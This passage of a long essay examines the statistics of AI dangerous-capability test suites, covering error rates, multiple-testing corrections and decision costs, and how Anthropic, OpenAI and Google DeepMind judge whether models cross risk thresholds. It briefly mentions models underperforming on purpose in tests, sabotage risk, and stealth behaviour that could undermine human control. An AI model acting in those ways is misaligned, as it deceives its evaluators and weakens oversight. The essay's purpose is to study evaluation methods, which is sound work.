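| Equally weighted score | 5% | 36% |
| Any alarm, then a study of that domain | 4.6% | 85% |

The table has no row for overall judgment by named people because nobody knows its error rates. Unlike a formula, people can notice that an alarm came from a broken test, or that two weak results reflect the same worrying behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that the people who decide be separate from those who run the tests, have the authority to stop a launch and formally accept the remaining risk, so that it stays clear who is responsible. Even then, the same committee may judge inconsistently,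 dismissing a lone biological alarm in a busy month and acting on it in a quiet one. A developer could estimate its committee's error rates by showing the members a mix of simulated results from harmless and dangerous models and recording their decisions. Gekker and colleagues advise asking early whether experts will interpret the results or an automatic system will decide, because the answer affects how the tests should be built.

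### Who has to prove what

The rules so far treat the model as harmless until a test raises an alarm. A developer could instead treat the model as dangerous until the tests clear it.

Under the first arrangement, the null hypothesis is that the model is safe in domain 1 *and* domain 2 *and* every other domain on the list. The alternative is that it is dangerous in domain 1 *or* domain 2 *or* any other. In set theory, "and" corresponds to an intersection and "or" to a union, so statisticians call a test that rejects the null after any single alarm a union-intersection test. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) cites *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction* (Roy, 1953) among the sources for the method. Every added test is another chance to reject the null wrongly, which produces the 64%. To hold the rate at 5%, the developer has to use a stricter cut-off for each test.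 The Bonferroni method, for instance, divides 5% by the number of tests.

Under the second arrangement, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in at least one domain, and the developer wants to show that it is safe in all of them. The developer tests each domain separately and launches only if the model passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger (1980; journal version 1982) worked out its properties for buyers of manufactured goods in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. His example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer who wants at most a 5% risk of accepting bad fabric can test each standard at 5%, without correcting for the number of tests.

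Berger's proof starts from the fact that a bad fabric fails at least one standard, say fire resistance. The buyer accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests, including the fire test, and a fabric that fails the fire standard passes that test at most 5% of the time. Having to pass eight other tests can only lower that chance. This holds however the tests are correlated, so a developer using this rule doesn't need to estimate shared error, which is difficult and which a correction for correlated tests requires. The risk of accepting a bad fabric is greatest when it narrowly fails one standard and is excellent on all the others, and the same applies to a model that is dangerous in only one domain.

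The protection depends on what counts as passing. To clear a domain, a model must score so low that a dangerous model would score that low at most 5% of the time. A test that doesn't flag a model is much weaker evidence of safety. Each biological test in the invented suite fails to flag a dangerous model 40% of the time, so a developer who has only one such test in a domain and clears every model it doesn't flag accepts a 40% chance of clearing a dangerous model there.

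Requiring a model to clear every test also holds back more harmless models. If a harmless model clears each of twenty independent tests 90% of the time, it clears them all only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues show that a rule of this kind requires correcting the tests' power, which here means the chance of clearing a model that deserves it, instead of their cut-offs. The simplest correction divides the acceptable failure rate by the number of tests. A harmless model will clear all twenty tests at least 90% of the time if it fails each one no more than 0.5% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, each test then needs slightly more than twice as many questions as it would for 90% power.

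A cleverer way of combining the tests probably won't avoid that drawback. Berger shows that, under certain conditions, no other rule in a broad class accepts good products more often for the same risk to the buyer. He and Jason Hsu did find more powerful tests for the related problem of generic drugs, where a manufacturer has to show that its version is neither too strong nor too weak. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, disagree about whether anyone should use these tests, because they can declare two drugs equivalent when the measured difference lies outside the permitted limits. Berger concedes that this is counterintuitive but considers the theory sound, while Senn finds it unacceptable in practice. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to clear a model whose measured score was over the threshold, which a safety committee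 seems unlikely to defend.

Spotify uses both arrangements in one rule. Tests must show that a change meant to increase the time people spend on music does so, and that it does not reduce podcast listening by more than a set margin. Further tests look for harm, such as more crashes, and others check that the experiment itself worked. An AI developer could copy this structure by requiring evidence that a model does not pose the gravest dangers, using ordinary alarms for lesser ones, and checking separately that each test was valid. This check matters because a broken test can make a dangerous model look safe. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an unexpectedly low score may mean that the test was set up badly or that the model underperformed on purpose.

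### When the number of tests matters

In *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, Rubin (2021) distinguishes three uses of multiple tests and argues that only one calls for a stricter cut-off. Here is how each use applies to a model release.

| Type of testing | Example of a claim | Results needed to support it | Stricter cut-off needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | The model is dangerous in at least one domain | One significant result among many | Yes |
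| Conjunction | The model is below the threshold in every domain | A significant result in every domain | No |
| Individual | The model has crossed the threshold on one particular test | A significant result on that test | No |

Rubin illustrates the difference with a comic strip in which scientists test twenty colours of jelly bean and find that green ones are linked to acne. The claim that jelly beans of some colour cause acne could have come from any of the twenty tests, so it needs a correction. The claim that green ones cause acne rests on one test, and Rubin would let the scientists make it at the usual 5% threshold. He grants that the chance of at least one false alarm among twenty tests is 64%, but that figure describes the whole set, and each test still has only a 5% chance of wrongly linking its own colour to acne. The statistician John Tukey made a similar point in 1953, that a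 doctor using a blood test to decide how to treat one patient has no reason to care how many other samples the laboratory processed that day.

This supports grouping comparisons by decision. If only the three biological tests determine the biological safeguards, the seventeen other tests, like the other patients' samples, are no reason to correct the biological results. The three biological tests do need a joint correction if an alarm from any one of them is enough to trigger the safeguards, because that is disjunction testing on a smaller scale.

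Rubin takes the argument further than many statisticians would. He holds that a researcher who corrects for three tests and finds one significant result may conclude only that at least one of the three effects is real, not which one. But researchers routinely use the Bonferroni method to make claims about individual hypotheses, and it limits the chance that even one of those claims is false, no matter which hypotheses are true.

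His position also has a practical weakness when applied to a release. Someone who runs twenty tests and writes only about the one that raised an alarm has chosen the claim after seeing the results. Each test still has a 5% error rate, but if the model is harmless, every alarm they report is false. A developer that makes twenty separate decisions at 5% each will wrongly restrict a harmless model in one domain per release on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of the restriction.

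### Setting the rule by the cost of each error

Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that approving a generic drug is a decision, not purely a problem of inference. He weighed the expected losses from each choice, and his results differed substantially from those of the usual significance tests. The same method can compare the rules for the invented suite.

Let acting on a harmless model cost 1 unit, and let missing a dangerous one cost *C* units. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the model is dangerous. If a rule acts on a share *F* of harmless models and a share *D* of dangerous ones, then

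expected cost = (1 − *p*) × *F* + *p* × (1 − *D*) × *C*.

Suppose *p* is 5% and a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on any alarm gives an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.642 + 0.05 × 0.027 × 100, or about 0.74 units per release. Waiting for three alarms gives 0.95 × 0.075 + 0.05 × 0.470 × 100, or about 2.42. The table also covers the other main rules, a lower value of *C*, and two rules that ignore the tests.

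| Rule | Expected cost if *C* is 10 | Expected cost if *C* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Any alarm | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| At least three alarms anywhere | 0.31 | 2.42 |
| Two alarms in the same domain | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| Any alarm, then a study of that domain | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Always act | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A bad decision rule can make a suite worse than no testing, even when each test in it is reasonably good. If a missed danger is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, a developer who acts on any alarm does worse than one who runs no tests and always launches. If it is a hundred times as bad, a developer who waits for three alarms does worse than one who restricts every model without testing it.

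Staged testing does well in both columns, but the figures leave out the burden of running the studies. It needs about one study per release, so if a study is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, the studies add roughly 0.1 to each figure. Without this addition, acting on any alarm is better than staged testing when a missed danger is more than about 91 times as bad as a false alarm.

An obvious objection is that nobody can supply these numbers. Estimates of the harm from an engineered pandemic differ by orders of magnitude, and there is no record of past releases from which to calculate *p*. The Frontier Model Forum says there is no agreed method for turning even the most realistic simulations into estimates of real-world risk. A developer also bears most of the losses from a delay, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger, so a developer's estimate of *C* is likely to be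 too low. Gekker and colleagues point out that over-strict tests can do less visible harm by eroding trust in testing, which then matters when a real danger appears.

Every rule implies something about how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm, even if the developer never estimates either. In the invented suite, acting on any alarm has a lower expected loss than waiting for three when *C* exceeds 1.28 × (1 − *p*)/*p*. A developer who thinks that 5% of such models are dangerous but still waits for three alarms is behaving as if a missed danger were less than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. If the developer thinks that 1% are dangerous, the figure is about 127.

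The implied ratio therefore depends on a probability that somebody has to state and on error rates that real suites seldom report. Even so, a committee can use the ratio without quantifying the harm of either error. It only has to judge whether missing a biological danger would be more or less than 24 times as bad as delaying a safe model. Many people would answer that without hesitation, and if they answer "more", they should require fewer than three alarms before delaying a model.

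## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide from a suite

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that defines dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards for each. At all three, people decide whether a model has reached such a level, and they don't rely on a test score alone. Their rules are therefore closer to judgment by a committee than to any of the formulas for the invented suite. Google DeepMind uses a staged procedure before that judgment, in which a high score leads to a closer review.

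| Developer | Results that count | Does a score settle the verdict? | Who decides | What follows if the model has reached the level | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated tests, expert trials, staff experience, outside testing | No | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (for Opus 4.6) | Stronger safeguards and security | Overall judgment |
| OpenAI | Test results and expert assessments | No | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | Safeguards before release, or during development at the higher level | Overall judgment |
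| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests, expert review, outside testing | No, but a high score triggers a review | An internal "governance function" | Safeguards, security and a written safety argument | Staged, then overall judgment |

### Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen staff

Most of the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6 were rule-out evaluations. Anthropic takes a low score on such a test to show that the model has not reached a capability threshold. A high score means that the test can no longer rule this out, but it doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic also uses rule-in evaluations, which require consistent success on harder tasks, but their results aren't decisive either. Specialist teams summarise the results, a separate internal team criticises the summary, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the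 decision based on all the evidence.

Rule-out tests reverse the multiple comparisons problem. If one low score were enough to clear a model, every extra test would give a dangerous model another chance to be wrongly cleared. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring low on each of six independent tests, its chance of at least one low score is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. A developer can avoid this by requiring low scores on every test, as Berger's fabric buyer would, or by naming the decisive test in advance. Anthropic's definition of a rule-out evaluation does not specify which approach to use.

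A model crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. The company had set pass marks on a group of programming and machine-learning tasks, and Opus 4.6 met most of them.

| Task | Preset threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | Best result 190 times faster, or 427 with an experimental scaffold |
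| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Building a scaffold that improves a weaker model | Score of 0.9 | Best score 0.975 |
| Forecasting, hard version | Error no higher than 5.3 | Lowest error 5.86 |

Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best result. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 30 runs is about two standard deviations above the average. The model's average also passed the threshold on the low-level code and scaffold tasks, so luck doesn't explain those high scores. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about 40 hours to speed up the low-level code 300-fold. It concluded that the tasks were no longer useful for ruling out the threshold, rather than using the one low score, on forecasting, to clear the model.

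The verdict then rested mainly on staff impressions and a survey. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of making the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Yes answers fell from five to zero, and Anthropic gave "0 of 16" as the main basis for its verdict.

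Following up only the yes answers can remove mistaken yeses but not mistaken noes. Suppose eight of the sixteen believed the model could replace a researcher, and one person in five misread the question. The first count would average eight yeses, and correcting only the mistaken ones would lower the average to 6.4. A bias of that size cannot make a divided staff unanimous. A more worrying problem is that people may change an answer simply because their employer has questioned it. An anonymous follow-up to all sixteen would have dealt with both problems.

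The survey also had no preset threshold. Anthropic would broadly expect a model over the line to receive "many" yes answers across most or all of its internal research areas, but it had not decided whether five out of sixteen would be many. If the sixteen were a random sample of staff with independent opinions, even a result of zero would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff saying yes. But Anthropic chose the sample to include ordinary users, whereas earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. It acknowledges that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, and that light users may not know the model well enough to judge.

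Anthropic called this rule-out more tenuous than for any previous model and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also prepared a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as the policy required only for models over the threshold. The security standard for that threshold was already in place. These precautions limited the harm that could follow if the rule-out was wrong.

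### The policy rewrite of February 2026

Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The system cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 show how the thresholds changed.

| Area | Threshold applied to Opus 4.6 | Threshold applied to Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress |
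| Weapons, lower level | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Much the same, for chemical and biological weapons |
| Weapons, higher level | Substantially help state programmes with moderate resources | Stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon |

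The threshold for AI research is now much higher. A model that could do an entry-level job but not a senior one would have crossed the old threshold, but it would cross the new one only if it dramatically accelerated AI progress. Dramatic acceleration resembles what used to be a separate, higher threshold. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing its research staff, "especially relatively senior ones", which leaves open whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. The February and September verdicts both found that a model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but the threshold was different each time.

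The rewritten policy also made less depend on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the AI research threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic now regularly publishes risk reports covering all its models, whether or not any has crossed a threshold. The August 2026 report covers its models and practices as of 15 July. These reports give outsiders a regular account of the risks, but outsiders no longer get an earlier warning that automated research is close.

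Some numbers inform Anthropic's AI research verdict for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI, and finds none. It also has an internal test, CoBench, in which a model diagnoses problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so it treats Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence against replacement. This published threshold can only help rule out replacement, because a score above 85% would not prove that the model could replace anyone.

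The main evidence is still the experience of staff who used the model every day. Outsiders cannot check much of the rest, because Anthropic has removed many of its measures of research acceleration from the public risk report. Anthropic also says these measures lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR ran a few tests over ten working days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a member of staff, and did not set out to check compliance with the threshold. Because the two assessments share so much evidence, their agreement is less informative than agreement between independent assessments would be.

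### Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons

Anthropic sets benchmarks of "notable capability" on its automated tests for biological weapons. The first four rows below cover known weapons and the last three cover novel ones.

| Automated test | Benchmark of notable capability | Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 | Yes |
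| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 | Yes |
| DNA screening test | All criteria met for all 10 targets by at least one method | 1 of 10 targets | No |
| RNA task, design score | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants; second benchmark, above the best participant | Above the 75th percentile | First only |
| RNA task, prediction score | Same two benchmarks | Above the 90th percentile | First only |
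| Viral protein task | Average above that of a standard protein model | Above it | Yes |

The model exceeded at least one benchmark on both tests for novel weapons, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the higher weapons threshold. Anthropic regards high scores on these tests as necessary but not sufficient for that level of ability. The lower threshold was barely in question because Anthropic had already treated earlier, weaker models as if they had crossed it.

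One of the model's eight attempts on the RNA task beat the best of the 57 human participants at prediction. Taken alone, that is weak evidence of superhuman skill, because if the model's attempts came from the same distribution as the human scores, the best of all 65 would be one of the model's 12% of the time. Anthropic's benchmark uses the average of the attempts, which avoids rewarding the model for having eight chances.

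The verdict depended more on experts who worked with the model. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology experts gave a median rating of 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert in this programme has yet given any model a 4, roughly the level the higher threshold describes.

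Anthropic lists four weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 that it considers disqualifying: the model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgment, sometimes misstates the conclusions of published research, and gives overconfident technical estimates. The first two also counted against its predecessor, Mythos 5, and expert testing of Mythos 5.1 revealed the other two. Users often needed expertise to catch the model's mistakes, which is a good reason to doubt that it could substitute for an expert.

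Another exercise suggests the opposite. Five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with a language model expert to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. But five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the two groups were equally good, the specialist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so a simple ranking could not have shown a difference at the 5% level.

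The experts generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than those of the finished model. Anthropic observed similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its verdict, with modestly less confidence. It also gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biological safeguards as Mythos 5, which are stricter than those on weaker models such as Opus 5. In the cost formula for the invented suite, such safeguards lower *C*, the cost of a missed danger, so being wrong about the threshold does less harm.

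### OpenAI's two levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, and defines two levels in each. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release. Critical capability also requires them during development, The Decoder reports.

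OpenAI treats test results as indications that a model may have reached one of these levels, and supplements them with expert assessments. An internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision. The process relies on overall judgment, and new information can reopen an earlier assessment.

The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for containing almost nothing about the tests, which readers have to look for in the system cards. Its author doubts that the framework is much of a commitment. The criticism matters for error rates because a policy that defines a dangerous ability but not the tests for it lets staff choose both the comparisons and the cut-offs at each release. A pre-registered plan like the one-page example would remove much of that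 freedom without changing the framework.

OpenAI's wording can also make inconclusive evidence a reason to act. In August 2026 the company acted on a finding that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in its Astra model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Some inputs to the decision come from outside the suite. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. One argument for this is that a second dangerous model may add less harm than the first. However, the suite measures only the developer's model, and a rival may have released its model because of a missed signal. In that case, a developer that relaxed its rule in response would repeat the rival's mistake.

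### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

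Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it. When a model reaches the threshold, staff and sometimes outside experts assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The threshold is mainly meant to leave time to prepare in case a later model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. A lower threshold also increases statistical power. Suppose a score of 60 corresponds to the critical level and the standard error is 3 points. A model exactly at that level would score above 60 only half the time, but it would exceed an alert threshold of 55 about 95% of the time. A much weaker model, with a true score of 50, would trigger that alert about 5% of the time.

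The policy allows Google DeepMind to change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This prevents repeated alerts about a model that staff have already examined, but it can use up the safety margin. Raising the threshold in the example from 55 to 58 would cut the chance of an alert for a model at the critical level from 95% to 75%.

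Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the system worked for one model.

| Domain | Main result for Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and occasionally actionable information, but generally not new or complete enough to help much | Not reached | Not reached |
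| Cyber attacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 newer ones end to end | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than printed arguments on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 models on some tasks | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 tests of awareness of its situation and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | None given | Not reached |

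Google DeepMind reached the cyber result in stages. The older challenges test single steps of an attack, and Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the twelve hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Experts read the records, judged that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them as solved. The company had expected the older set to become too easy and had commissioned thirteen harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, which supported the conclusion that it was below the critical level.

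Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 98% of the time with 200. As with the best of several snapshots, comparing two models is fair only if both had the same number of attempts. The score of zero on the later stage's thirteen challenges is also less conclusive than it seems, because a model able to solve one such challenge in ten would still fail all thirteen 25% of the time. Google DeepMind calls these results preliminary and has kept its cyber safeguards in place.

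In the weapons domain, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Deep Think had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and showed no significant change on a virology test. The company had revised its framework between the two models, and Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of critical levels to identify the threats needing the strictest controls. It considers the new threshold better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept its precautions for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers still cannot tell whether the alert ended because of the model or because of the new threshold. Scoring Gemini 3 Pro against the old threshold as well would have answered that.

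In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks of significant but not severe harm. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The other covers stealth and awareness of the model's own situation, and a model reaches it when the company can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The Gemini 3 Pro report had used the same definition for an exploratory critical level, which had no explicit rule for accepting the risk. A model that reaches the tracked level now requires periodic risk assessments, which include how Google's own staff use it.

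A model below every tracked and critical level counts as an acceptable risk. A model that reaches any of these levels can be released publicly only after an internal governance function, which the policy does not identify further, judges the remaining risk acceptable. For critical levels, staff must also write a safety case, an argument, which others can assess, that the safeguards are sufficient. As at OpenAI, the availability of similar models elsewhere can count in favour of release.

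### Is judgment better than a fixed rule?

Fixed rules need tests that still distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and many no longer do. If Anthropic had treated the AI research scores of Opus 4.6 as binding, it would have declared that the model could replace a junior researcher, which none of the surveyed staff believed after the follow-up. Other tests measure the danger poorly. Anthropic says that its DNA screening test may fail approaches that would work and pass designs that would not. A rule that let this score override other evidence would have carried any such errors into the decision. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

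People can also notice when a comparison is misleading. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for similar work. They noticed it ran shorter investigations on the test, which may explain the difference. Judgment can also weigh against release. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cyber testing, though it believed its formal arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

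The weakness of overall judgment is that nobody has to say beforehand which result would change the verdict. Opus 4.6 passed most of its AI research thresholds, and Anthropic then turned to a survey that had no threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed benchmarks on both tests for novel weapons, and Anthropic based its verdict on the model's weaknesses. A version of Mythos 5.1 also scored in the range for a higher risk tier on a test of influence campaigns, and Anthropic classed that test as inconclusive. Each decision may have been right, but a developer that always found a reason to discount high scores would have produced the same record.

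A search for weaknesses has its own multiple comparisons problem. Suppose experts examine ten qualities of a model that really is dangerous, and each has an independent 20% chance of looking deficient. They will find at least one apparent weakness 89% of the time but four or more only 12% of the time, so the four that Anthropic lists are better evidence than one would be. The strength of that evidence depends on how many qualities the experts considered and how serious a fault had to be before it counted. A model with weaknesses might still replace a human expert, since human experts have weaknesses too.

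A developer could state in advance which results would change its mind and still leave the decision to people. The 85% mark on CoBench comes close to this, because it is the point at which that test would stop counting as evidence against replacement. Anthropic could do the same for biological weapons by announcing, before the next round of expert testing, how many ratings of 4 would lead it to treat the model as above the higher threshold. If the experts then gave that many and the company still judged the model to be below the threshold, it would have to publish its reasons. Anthropic could still discard a broken test, but would find it harder to discard a sound one because the result was unwelcome.

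## Correcting results for the number of tests, and when not to

A committee that wants to discount an alarm can make a respectable statistical argument that each result should meet a stricter standard because the team ran many tests. The best-known ways of setting that standard are the Bonferroni method, Sture Holm's 1979 refinement of it, and a more lenient method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. These methods can lead to very different conclusions from the same results.

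Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on ten safety tests, and the null hypothesis for each is that the new model is no worse. The p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.041, 0.09, 0.21, 0.48 and 0.77. With no correction, six tests have p-values below 0.05 and count as evidence that the new model is worse.

### Three corrections applied to ten results

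The Bonferroni method divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value has to be at or below 0.005, and only 0.001 and 0.004 are. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, because each harmless test has at most a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This holds however the tests are correlated and however many of the dangers are real. Frane, who defends correction against its critics, points out that the method also limits the expected number of false alarms, in this case to 0.05. In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, Bonferroni cut the family-wise error rate from 19% to 4.2%.

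Holm's method starts at the same cut-off and relaxes it step by step. The team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its cut-off, and does not count that result, or any with a larger p-value, as an alarm.

The relaxation still keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose seven of the ten tests cover areas where the model is harmless. At most three alarms can come before the first false one, because only three dangers are real. At least seven tests then remain, so the cut-off is no higher than 0.05/7. The chance that any of the seven harmless areas gives a p-value below that cut-off is at most 7 × 0.05/7, or 5%. The same reasoning works for any number of harmless areas and any correlation between the tests. Holm's method never gives fewer alarms than Bonferroni's, so it is usually the better choice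 for controlling the family-wise error rate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The team ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each rank by 0.05/10. It then finds the highest rank whose p-value is at or below the product, and counts every result up to that rank as an alarm. Here that is the fifth, whose p-value of 0.024 is just below 5 × 0.005 = 0.025. With a cut-off of 0.024 for every test, ten harmless tests would produce 0.24 false alarms on average, which is 4.8% of the five alarms observed and within the 5% limit. Including the sixth result would raise the cut-off to 0.041 and the estimated share to 0.41/6, or 6.8%.

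| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.05/10 = 0.005: alarm | 0.05/10 = 0.0050: alarm | 1 × 0.005 = 0.005: alarm |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005: alarm | 0.05/9 = 0.0056: alarm | 2 × 0.005 = 0.010: alarm |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005: no | 0.05/8 = 0.0063: no, stop | 3 × 0.005 = 0.015: alarm |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005: no | Not compared | 4 × 0.005 = 0.020: alarm |
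| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005: no | Not compared | 5 × 0.005 = 0.025: alarm |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005: no | Not compared | 6 × 0.005 = 0.030: no |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005: no | Not compared | 7 × 0.005 = 0.035: no |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005: no | Not compared | 8 × 0.005 = 0.040: no |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005: no | Not compared | 9 × 0.005 = 0.045: no |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.005: no | Not compared | 10 × 0.005 = 0.050: no |
| Alarms | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 |

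The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee is an average over many suites, so the share of alarms that are false may be much higher in any one suite. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive correlation. A stricter version works for any correlation by dividing each cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. It leaves one alarm in this example, fewer than Bonferroni does.

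These verdicts all depend on the size of the family. If the developer adds three tests that show no sign of danger, Benjamini–Hochberg gives two alarms instead of five. Holm still gives two, and Bonferroni gives one because its cut-off falls to 0.0038. This is another reason to fix the family in advance.

Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient than Bonferroni only when several p-values are low. If 0.012 were the smallest of the ten p-values and the other nine were unremarkable, it would have to meet the same 0.005 cut-off as under Bonferroni. If a biological test were the only one to raise an alarm in the invented suite of twenty, it would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less under any of the three methods, so none of them helps much with a danger that only one test can detect.

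Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to nine older models' published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Of the 36 pairs of models, 33 differed clearly. That left three pairs, all neighbours in the ranking, for which Holm's cut-off was 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Their p-values, estimated from the published scores with a normal approximation, are about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029. All three differences would be significant with no correction or under Benjamini–Hochberg, but none is under Holm. Chandrahas had only overall scores, and notes that a question-by-question comparison would be more powerful and might separate some of these pairs.

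### The cost in missed signals

A stricter cut-off misses more real dangers unless the test gets larger. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how much larger. When two models answer the same questions, the number of questions needed to detect a gap δ between them is

*N* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) × σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences. The cut-off in standard errors is *z*₁, which is 1.960 for a two-sided test at 5%. The second term, *z*₂, is 0.842 if the team wants 80% power. Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons raises *z*₁ to 3.227. The required sample grows by (3.227 + 0.842)²/(1.960 + 0.842)², or about 2.11. Because Holm's cut-offs are never stricter than Bonferroni's, 2.11 is also an upper limit for Holm.

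The table extends the calculation to other family sizes.

| Comparisons | Bonferroni cut-off | Power if the sample stays the same | Sample needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 66% | 1.33 times |
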